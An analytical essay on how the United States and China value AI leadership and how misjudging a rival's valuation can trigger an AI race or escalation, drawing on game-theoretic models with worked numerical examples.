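# Misjudging how much rival states value AI leadership, and how that affects escalation

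## What it means for a state to value AI leadership

Governments have come to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national power, and the United States and China compete in it more intensely than any other pair of states. Each decides how much to spend, what technology to withhold from the other and, at the extreme, whether to use sabotage or force. These decisions rest partly on a guess about how much the other side wants to be ahead and what it would sacrifice or risk to get there. The guess can be badly wrong because each government has what theorists of war call private information, meaning knowledge of its own aims and resolve that its rival cannot observe.

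Most of the actual competitors are companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leading on the American side and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the strongest Chinese developers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the analyst Dan Wang estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023. The gap looks different on other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).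 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting by convincing it that the action would probably fail or do it more harm than good. In a race, each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it expects the other to do so. A preventive attack uses force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop a rival from growing stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an attack that looks imminent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller lists the likely targets of a preventive attack on AI as laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Escalation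 is any step up to a more dangerous kind of contest, such as from trade restrictions to sabotage, or from sabotage to open war.

### Valuation, and what a state would give up for it

A state's valuation of AI leadership is how much better off it believes it would be leading in AI than trailing a rival. The valuation can be high because the state expects leading to be very good or because it expects trailing to be very bad. The state may also be wrong about how much better off it would be. Formal models of racing use a similar concept, the first-mover advantage, which is the extra benefit of reaching a capability before a rival.

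People disagree about how wrong states' valuations of AI leadership are. The highest valuations come from people who expect a great deal from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. They think that whoever develops it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Mueller sorts these hopes into four categories: military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

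James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the hoped-for military advantages of AGI would mostly not materialize against a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. He argues that a disarming first strike would be a very complex operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in by boat. Fearon grants that AGI could help in conventional fighting, such as by improving targeting in a war over Taiwan. But a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power, or coerce it on matters it cares about deeply. Leaders who accept this argument should value the lead mainly for its economic returns and some battlefield gains.

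Mueller's answer, in effect, is that what leaders believe matters more than what is true. Anyone estimating how much a rival values AI leadership has to take the same view. An American official who finds Fearon's argument unpersuasive still needs to ask whether Chinese officials find it persuasive, because how much they value AI leadership depends on their own beliefs.

Knowing how much a state values AI leadership is not enough to predict what it will do. Willingness to pay is the money, growth and political goodwill a state would give up for AI leadership. Tolerance of technical risk is its readiness to accept accidents, or systems it cannot fully control, for the sake of speed. Resolve is the risk of conflict it would accept rather than give way. A state can easily have much of one and little of another. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary,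 Pete Hegseth, as holding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want of it. This expresses a high tolerance for technical risk, but a reader in Beijing could not tell from it whether Washington would accept a war over AI.

A state's AI capability is also distinct from how much it values leadership. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power partly because of American export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology to named countries or users. A seven-to-one gap in computing capacity is therefore a measure of China's capability and only weak evidence of its ambitions. Capability also doesn't determine how much a lead would be worth to a state. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington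 think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that doing so could sometimes prove unworkable.

Beliefs about timing can more subtly obscure how much a state values AI leadership. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts AI that can do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller expects no AGI before the 2030s and more than a few years of integration after that. Two governments that valued leadership equally would behave very differently if one believed Brundage and the other believed Mueller. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread together among American policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, namely that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. Only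 the third concerns what leadership is worth, and a foreign observer who sees Washington hurrying cannot easily tell which idea explains the hurry.

That leaves purpose. A security-seeking state wants a lead so as not to be dominated; an ambitious state wants one so as to dominate. Suppose two such states score their possible positions from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | Trailing the rival | Level with the rival | Leading the rival |
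|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking state | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Ambitious state | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Both states have a valuation of 10. The security-seeking state would get nearly everything it wants from a tie, so an agreement that reliably kept the two sides level would satisfy it. The ambitious state would consider the same agreement almost worthless. Real states do not publish such scores, and their rhetoric often suggests both motives. The Trump administration, for example, has expressed ambition and fear. Arbel and Tokson note that its AI Action Plan of 2025 makes global dominance the goal, while Vice President Vance has defended moving fast by warning that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

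### Leadership in what?

AI leadership can mean being ahead of rivals in the quality of the best models, in computing power and chips, in military use, or in adoption across the economy. A state may value one of these highly and another hardly at all. In 2025, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, two American security analysts, counted five separate AI races between the United States and China. According to a summary of their argument, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the United States has a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI and a much shakier position in the other four.

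*China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings Institution piece by Kyle Chan, a China specialist there, describes Chinese developers as competing on goals other than AGI, mainly efficient models, wide adoption and AI in machines and factories. Chan (2026) went further in testimony to a House committee that April, denying that Chinese policymakers aim at AGI at all. Stokes, writing for CNAS, is more cautious, saying that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

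*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, points out that the Chinese phrase often translated as "AGI" can equally mean "general AI", a broad-purpose technology meant to raise industrial productivity. According to American Affairs, the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. With electricity, how many factories a country wired up matters more than whether it was first to develop the technology. A government that thinks this way could care a great deal about AI and very little about being first to AGI.

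Even so, putting robots in factories doesn't prove that a state is indifferent to AGI. American Affairs also describes a Chinese school of thought that doubts larger language models will lead to AGI and expects machines that learn from the physical world to get there instead. Chinese spending on robotics might therefore reflect a desire for productivity, a bet on AGI by another route, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the spending alone.

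A state's choices between competing goals, where they exist, are better evidence of what it values. Wang reports that Beijing wants its laboratories to buy domestic chips, but expects those chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. A government that put the best models above everything else would presumably let its laboratories buy the best chips available. The pressure to buy domestic chips suggests that, at the margin, Beijing values independence in chips more than speed at the frontier of AI models. It might also reflect a judgement that competition at the frontier will be long and that foreign chips will not stay available.

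Foreign adoption of a country's AI models is valuable in its own right. In a joint report on Chinese models from November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The chairmen see a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese models, and they compare it with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The report's findings also support a more ordinary explanation, that businesses use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Low prices are consistent with both a strategy of dependence and ordinary competition for customers. In either case, a country can gain wide adoption abroad while its own models remain months behind the frontier.

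The kind of prize also affects what sort of contest follows. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, which has one winner, from an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many rounds and many winners, and a platform race. It argues that Washington is fighting an arms race while the real contest is mostly about innovation and platforms, where success depends on how widely people use the technology. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in military AI is temporary because weapons know-how spreads, so a state could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. A government that says it wants "leadership" may therefore mean being ahead next year or winning permanently, which are very different goals.

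### Four awkward cases

The definitions are only useful if they give sensible answers where spending, ambition and willingness to fight point in different directions.

A fast follower is a state content to let a rival go first and then copy and apply the results. It may spend heavily on this and still be unwilling to fight over coming second. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be such a state. Beijing could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to put the technology to better use afterwards. It would then prioritize espionage over attacks on American laboratories, which would wreck the work it hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built. Mueller presents all of this as a possibility planners should keep in mind, not as a finding about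 what Beijing has decided.

A state can value AI highly without placing much value on leading in it. A fast follower, for example, sees only a small gap between leading and trailing, because trailing delays it by a few months. Its total AI budget reflects how much it wants AI. Its willingness to pay for leadership is only the extra it would spend to be in front rather than close behind, and no published budget separates that amount from the rest.

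Its calm also depends on AI advances staying easy to copy. Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to expect that. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but four months later DeepSeek released a model that had mastered the same approach. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges in which three Chinese firms used fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. Arbel and Tokson also cite counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted decades because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can download. An AI that improves itself might also let a leader pull away, although they doubt it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*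 (2026) notes that analysts disagree about which pattern will hold. If China's leaders came to expect that copying would soon get slow and expensive, they would suddenly value leadership much more, even if their ambitions hadn't changed.

A state can also spend almost nothing on AI leadership and still be willing to attack over it. Suppose its leaders conclude that no amount of spending would let them catch up, but would sooner strike than live under a rival's domination. They value leadership highly, entirely because they dread trailing. They might pay a lot for the lead if money could buy it, but since it can't, they keep the budget small, and a rival who judged them by their spending would miss the danger. Mueller thinks attacking would look most tempting to leaders who expect that falling behind could threaten their state's survival or its standing as a leading power, and these leaders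 fit that description.

Such a state is also hard to deter. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating deterrence as a mix of credible threats and assurances, and notes that it requires knowing what the adversary values. A threat works by making an attack look worse than holding back. If leaders think holding back means subjugation, the threat has to be enormous, and assuring them that they will not be dominated might work better.

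Firms and governments can want different things, so a state's valuation of AI leadership is best taken as that of the people who decide on public money, trade law and the use of force. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about reaching AGI, and Alibaba plans to put more than $53 billion into AI over three years, while Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption. An American analyst who judged Beijing's valuation by adding up such corporate plans would be mistaking the hopes of Alibaba's management for the government's. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about Washington on a larger scale, since the same source puts the 2026 investment plans of four American companies at $650 billion.

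Firms and states are not fully separate, though. A government with no particular wish for AGI might still seize it if one of its companies built it, and Wang observes that the heads of Chinese laboratories never forget what Beijing did to the entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020. Companies also influence governments. Arbel and Tokson quote an American technology lobbyist who cited the race with China to argue against state-level regulation. A rival can therefore reasonably prepare for what a company may build, whatever the government currently wants, but it is wrong to treat the company's ambition as evidence of the government's purpose or resolve.

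The last case is a state that wants the lead only because it thinks its rival does. Otherwise, it would be happy with useful AI and no contest. It still has a high valuation under the definition above, which covers what a state believes regardless of where the belief came from. Unlike in the other cases, its interest in leading would mostly disappear if it became convinced that its rival did not care. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can bring one about in this way, as each country's investment looks hostile to the other and provokes more. Scholars call such a sequence a spiral. Spirals make misjudgement hard to study. Suppose state X wrongly believes that state Y is desperate to lead, and speeds up. Y takes fright and becomes desperate to lead. By the time anyone checks, X's belief is true, and the evidence that it began as a mistake has gone.

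### Ways of guessing wrong

A government can overestimate or underestimate how much a rival values AI leadership. Washington would overestimate it by mistaking a fast follower for a state racing to lead. It would underestimate it by mistaking a chip shortage for a lack of interest, or by overlooking a quiet state that would rather attack than submit. A government can also misjudge a rival's willingness to pay, tolerance of technical risk, and resolve, each separately. For example, it might judge correctly that its rival badly wants the lead and still greatly overestimate the rival's readiness to fight for it.

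A state can also misjudge which kind of AI leadership its rival wants. *Two Loops* argues that Chinese factories generate industrial data as they use AI, and that open models reduce the computing power this takes. Even successful controls on the chips for training large models may therefore not stop China from building an advantage in its physical economy. In that case, an American policy could protect the lead in AGI without addressing the advantage China was seeking. It might also provoke China by threatening something China valued for other reasons, such as independence in chips.

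A state can also misjudge why its rival wants the lead, taking a security-seeking state for an ambitious one or the reverse. The two states in the table above value the lead equally, so even a perfect estimate of how much they want it would not prevent this error. Reassurance suits a state that fears domination, but an ambitious state may use the extra time it gains from reassurance to pursue its own aims.

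Misreading a rival may do no harm if a state would race as fast as it could whatever the rival wanted. Researchers also disagree about how much of the danger comes from misreading. Kreps sees the main risk in the long period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and can easily miscalculate. Brundage sees it in speed itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. If Brundage is right, two governments that understood each other perfectly could still race into a disaster, and better guesses would help only to the extent that they slowed the race. So it matters which errors (overestimating how much a rival values leadership, underestimating it, or mistaking the prize it wants or its purpose in seeking it) make a race or an attack more likely, and under what conditions.

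## How misjudged valuations can start a race

A wrong guess about a rival can start a race only if it changes what a state does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when that happens, using a model simple enough to work through by hand, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

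Exactly one of the two countries reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B, which reflects what it can gain by adopting the technology later. A − B is therefore how much a state values leadership, meaning reaching AGI first. If both countries choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for cross-border harms such as losing control of an AI system, its misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, or instability that ends in a great-power conflict.

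How much accelerating improves a country's prospects depends on how far it shifts the odds and how large the prize is. Call the improvement g:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A state that accelerates against a cautious rival gains g and loses c. If the rival is already accelerating, the state loses c whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating gains it g with no further loss.

If g is larger than c, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and bear the cost c, although both would have been better off staying cautious. If g is smaller than c, a country prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. This is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. Mutual caution is better for both countries, but neither will choose it without some confidence that the other will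 too.

### A race that neither side wanted

Suppose A is 15, B is 5, x is 0.3 and c is 4 (the numbers are invented). Each state's valuation is 10 and g is 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is half of c, so the states are in a coordination game. The payoffs to one of them are:

| | Rival cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State cautious | 10 | 4 |
| State accelerates | 8 | 6 |

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know these numbers and judge them alike, and they list private information and differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. Real governments do not know a rival's A and B. Suppose a state thinks its rival will accelerate with probability q. Accelerating then changes the state's own payoff by g − c with probability 1 − q, and by g with probability q. The average change is g − (1 − q)c, which is positive when

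q > 1 − g/c

In the example, the threshold is 0.5, so a state does best to accelerate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to accelerate.

A rival would accelerate regardless of its expectations only if its g exceeded 4, which requires a valuation above 20 when x is 0.3. Suppose both states value the lead at 10, but each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other values it at more than 20. Both accelerate, and each ends up with 6 instead of 10. Both reasoned soundly from their beliefs, but neither will discover its mistake by watching the other, because a rival that valued the lead at 25 would have behaved the same way.

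A state can judge its rival's valuation correctly and still end up racing. If Washington knew that Beijing valued the lead at 10, but thought Beijing had wrongly concluded that Washington valued it at 25, it would expect Beijing to accelerate out of fear and would accelerate first. Beliefs about x matter too. If a cautious state had a one-in-ten chance against an accelerating rival, any valuation above 10 would be enough to make a state race unconditionally. An analyst who thinks small differences in speed decide the outcome will therefore see states committed to racing where another analyst, with the same estimates of their valuations, sees states that would race out of fear.

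The United States may now be making this kind of mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while a narrative that the race is already under way has taken hold in the United States. They cite a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They want Washington to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. Their reading of China is contested, but if it is right, American acceleration could prompt China to start racing.

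### What each mistake costs

In a false alarm, a state accelerates because it wrongly expects its rival to. In a false calm, it stays cautious while its rival accelerates. The losses below are relative to what the state would have received had it guessed right.

| Mistake | Loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, rival stays cautious | c − g | 2 |
| False alarm, rival follows | c | 4 |
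| False calm | g | 2 |

In a coordination game c is larger than g by definition, so the worst of the three is a false alarm that leads the rival to accelerate too. A state that expects this response should therefore be more confident that the rival will accelerate anyway before accelerating itself. If the rival is certain to follow, accelerating yields 6, while caution yields 10 against a cautious rival and 4 against one that was going to accelerate anyway. Accelerating is then worthwhile only if q exceeds c/(c + g), which is two thirds instead of one half.

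There is some experimental evidence that people follow a rival's unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half but added to the risk of a setback. They varied the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent and expected higher risk to make people more careful. Their planned comparison, between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, showed no difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

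These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests failed, so they need replication. The players were also individuals who risked only their own winnings, whereas both countries bear the cost c. Sharing that cost might make people more cautious, or it might make them less cautious because a careful player would also suffer from a careless player's choices.

The ranking of mistakes assumes that both states see the shared harm as larger than the gain from speed. A state that expects its rival to use AGI to subjugate it will put B very low, which raises g and may push it past c. In that case, false calm becomes the worse mistake. The ranking also assumes that the harm is equally likely whether either state rushes or both do. If two accelerating countries cause more harm than one, which Abraham and colleagues mention as a possible extension, the ranking becomes stronger, because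 matching an accelerating rival then adds to the danger. The ranking leaves out the possibility that one side attacks the other to stop it.

Misjudging a rival often makes no difference. Suppose a state has a valuation of 25, with A at 30 and B at 5. Its g is 5, so it gains from accelerating however much its rival values leadership, and better intelligence about the rival would not slow it down. Similarly, a state with a threshold of 0.5 stays cautious whether it puts the chance of its rival accelerating at the true 10 percent or mistakenly at 40 percent. Mistaking a rival's valuation of 22 for one of 40 is also harmless, because a rival with either valuation would race. An error is dangerous when it moves a state across its threshold, and even a small error can do this. With a threshold of 0.5, a state that believes q is 0.48 could start racing after one alarming speech.

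Even states with very high valuations may hold back if they can respond to each other over time. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose again each round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Each country promises to stay cautious as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently after any breach. If caution and acceleration yield the same returns before AGI arrives, the chance of AGI arriving in a given round has to be less than c/g for restraint to hold. That limit is 80 percent for two states with a valuation of 25, and 20 percent for two states with a valuation of 100.

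A round here is the time it takes to notice a breach and respond to it. A government that expects AGI in the 2040s could comfortably keep such a promise, but one that expects AGI within months, and doubts it would spot a rival's sprint in time, has little reason to trust it.

### How a small doubt can unravel restraint

In the cases so far, a state needed a fairly strong suspicion before it would race, but a faint one can be enough if each side also worries about the other's suspicions. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two sides that don't want to fight may each consider striking because each fears that the other will strike out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström turned this into a precise result about arms races in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004).

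In their model, two countries decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which can be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. Nearly every possible country would prefer that neither side build, but there is a very small chance that a country finds building worthwhile whatever the other does. Countries with slightly higher costs build because of that small chance of facing an armed rival. This makes a rival more likely to build, which leads countries with still higher costs to build too, and the process can continue until everyone builds.

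The same thing happens with the payoffs from the AGI example if x stays at 0.3, c stays at 4, and each state knows its own valuation but thinks its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 21.

1. Only a rival with a valuation above 20 races unconditionally. The chance of that is one in 21, or about 5 percent.
2. A state with a valuation above about 19 has a threshold q below 5 percent, so it races too. The chance that a rival races is now about 9 percent.
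3. That is enough for any state with a valuation above about 18, which takes the chance to nearly 14 percent.
4. By the sixteenth step, states with a valuation of 10 have joined in. The process does not stop until every state with any wish to lead is racing.

The two states both value the lead at 10 and judge the odds correctly, but they race because each has a reasonable doubt about the other and knows that the other has a similar doubt.

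Whether the chain runs to the end depends on how the possible types of rival are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström show that it does when, for every possible cost of building, the probability that a rival's cost is no higher, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least as large as that cost. An even spread of types satisfies this condition. The chain breaks if intermediate types are rare. For example, if there is the same 5 percent chance of a committed racer but every other possible rival has a valuation between 5 and 15, even the keenest of these others would need to see a 25 percent chance of acceleration before it moved, so none of them does. A government worried about unravelling should therefore ask how likely its rival is to be almost as keen as a committed racer, as well as how likely it is to be one. The chain also fails to start if one side's preferences are common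 knowledge, because it requires each side to be unsure of the other's.

Talk can sometimes prevent such a race, even though every state has a reason to sound peaceful so that its rival will hold back. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the mildest states and the committed armers both send a conciliatory message, while the states in between send a tough one. Two states that have both sent tough messages then refrain from building, because each has learned that the other is not a committed armer. After two conciliatory messages, each state still faces some chance that the other is a committed armer, but it knows that the other is not one of the intermediate states through which the race would otherwise spread. If committed armers are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

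The result requires governments to interpret a threatening speech as mildly reassuring, which is a lot to expect. Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides will race whatever they hear. It can also be used to deceive, and Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 agreement to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, which he did not intend to respect.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a similar doubt in a race over time. Their players are two companies, though they note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Each company advances its technology until it stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out both companies grows as the leading technology advances. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will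 see this and want to stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

In a model where each company suspects the other of being a "crazy type" that will never stop, the race always ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational companies almost never race forever. Faster detection can tempt companies at intermediate levels of trust to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves. This temptation goes away only when detection is very fast. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make an AI race harder to stop, which matters for any plan to verify an agreement.

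### Whether fear of disaster helps

In the two-country model, raising the danger, c, makes states harder to frighten into racing but does not rule out a race. With g at 2, the threshold q rises from 0.5 when c is 4 to 0.75 when c is 8 and 0.95 when c is 40.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) build on this idea in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the premises of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous, because a rival might attack to avoid being subjugated, such a powerful system would be disastrous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. They model the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, two states that hold back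 get 10 each, two that race get 1 each, and a lone racer gets 2 while the other state gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should race only if it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will.

But they also give an example of how a guess about a rival can override fear of extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, it will go ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, it would not. When the estimate for China is close to 10 percent, an error of a few percentage points would be enough to change American policy.

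Their optimism also depends on states being security-seeking, since an ambitious state sees little value in a tie. States' goals don't matter in this way in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because somebody always builds AGI first and a tie is impossible, so only the difference between winning and losing counts. A model in which both states can abstain has to account for why each wants a lead. It also raises the question of whether a leading state could convince others that it would not abuse its power, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats as a signalling game.

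Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a larger shared disaster does not deter racing at all. If the first AGI deployed turns out to be safe, the player who deployed it gets its value and the other gets little or nothing. If it turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same disaster, so the disaster cancels out when a player compares coming first with coming second.

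Suppose deployment costs 4, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each side 100, and the winner takes everything. Being first is better than being second if AGI is worth more than 5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than 30. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster would cost each side 200, the region widens to between 5 and 55.

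The same cancellation occurs in the earlier model. When a state is certain that its rival will accelerate, q is 1, and c disappears from g − (1 − q)c. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. Tan starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues start before the race has begun. So fear of disaster restrains a state only while it thinks its rival might hold back. A government that wrongly becomes certain that its rival is determined to race will stop responding to even well-founded safety warnings, because it expects the danger to arrive anyway.

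Tan's result is probably too strong for real states. A government that waits may not face a rival that deploys an equally unsafe system at the same moment. The rival might deploy later, after more safety research, or not at all, and either would give waiting some value. The paper also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, the point that people who study AI and national power dispute most.

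Tan also shows that a state could race because it overestimates how safe its own AGI would be compared with its rival's. If a state thinks its safety work is better, being first seems to protect the whole world. In the example above, a state that gave itself an 80 percent chance of building a safe AGI and its rival only 70 percent would expect to gain 10 from the added safety alone. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would want to be first even if AGI had no economic value. Two states could each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong, and they could race even if they estimated each other's valuations perfectly.

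*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these possibilities in one model of superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Four situations can result, depending on the gap in capability between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built.

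| Situation | When it arises | What states do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both fear losing control so much that racing offers nothing | Both pause |
| Preemption | Coming second looks worse than the risk, typically when the rivals are nearly level | Both race |
| Trust | Both prefer a mutual pause but dread pausing alone | Either both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader can afford to pause, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

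A state's guess about its rival most clearly decides the outcome in Trust. A state that overestimates how much its rival fears coming second will mistake Trust for Preemption, and will race when it could have had a pause. In Subversion, which is impossible in a model with two identical countries, a leader's restraint may do little if the laggard thinks it still has a chance. Roussel and colleagues find that mutual pauses become easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

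### Misjudging strength instead of desire

Governments often infer how much a rival wants to lead from its progress, so errors about capability and errors about valuation are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) considers only errors about capability. In its model, two states choose how much speed to sacrifice for safety, and the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster that harms both. Both states know how much each would lose if its rival won, so the model does not cover misjudged valuations. It does show that both invest less in safety when this loss is larger.

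If each state knows only its own strength, weak states take the most risks because they assume they are behind. If strengths are public, states cut corners when they are nearly level and take fewer risks when they are far apart. Making strengths public reduces the danger in most cases but increases it when a tiny lead is enough to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a similar race, adds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

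The missile race of the late 1950s shows how a misjudgement of a rival's strength can start a build-up that continues after the misjudgement is corrected. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 American officials had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. This suggests that the build-up by then had other causes, or that the Soviet response had made the threat real.

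The United States also set out to build the first atomic bomb partly because it overestimated Germany. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### What two-player models leave out

All of these models reduce a contest among many players to two, and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player simplification by pointing out that few countries have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. That is reasonable today, but further entrants would make restraint more fragile. If one accelerating country is enough to cause the shared harm, a state has to consider the chance that at least one rival will accelerate. In the worked example, caution is the better choice against one rival with a 20 percent chance of accelerating. With four such rivals acting independently,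 the chance that at least one accelerates is 59 percent. The payoffs would also change, because more states would be competing for the prize, so this figure indicates only the direction of the effect.

The assumption that a state acts as a single decision-maker is harder to defend. Abraham and colleagues suppose that countries direct the pace of development and can always speed it up. In the United States, companies set most of the pace, and they face a coordination game of their own. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted anyone could enforce such an agreement. An American government could therefore prefer caution while its companies raced each other. The model cannot represent this, because it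 treats a country's actions as its government's choices.

The two-country model's only cost is the shared one, so it omits the money a state spends on racing. It therefore implies that once a rival has accelerated, any state with the slightest preference for winning should follow, which is implausible for a fast follower. If accelerating also costs a state k in money and forgone growth, the state accelerates only if g − (1 − q)c exceeds k. A fast follower with a valuation of 1 has a g of 0.2, so if k were 0.3, it would not accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was racing. An American false alarm about such a state would cost the United States something but would not start a race. Coming second could even be better if the follower avoided the leader's mistakes, and a state that believed this would never accelerate.

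Pressure does not necessarily produce counter-pressure. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies a bargaining game in which hostility provokes hostility only when conflict would do little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a tougher rival makes a state more inclined to back down. By that logic, a Chinese leadership that thought the race lost might respond to American acceleration by giving up on AGI and concentrating on applications. Which pattern holds for AI depends on how large leaders think the first-mover advantage is, and their rivals can misjudge that belief.

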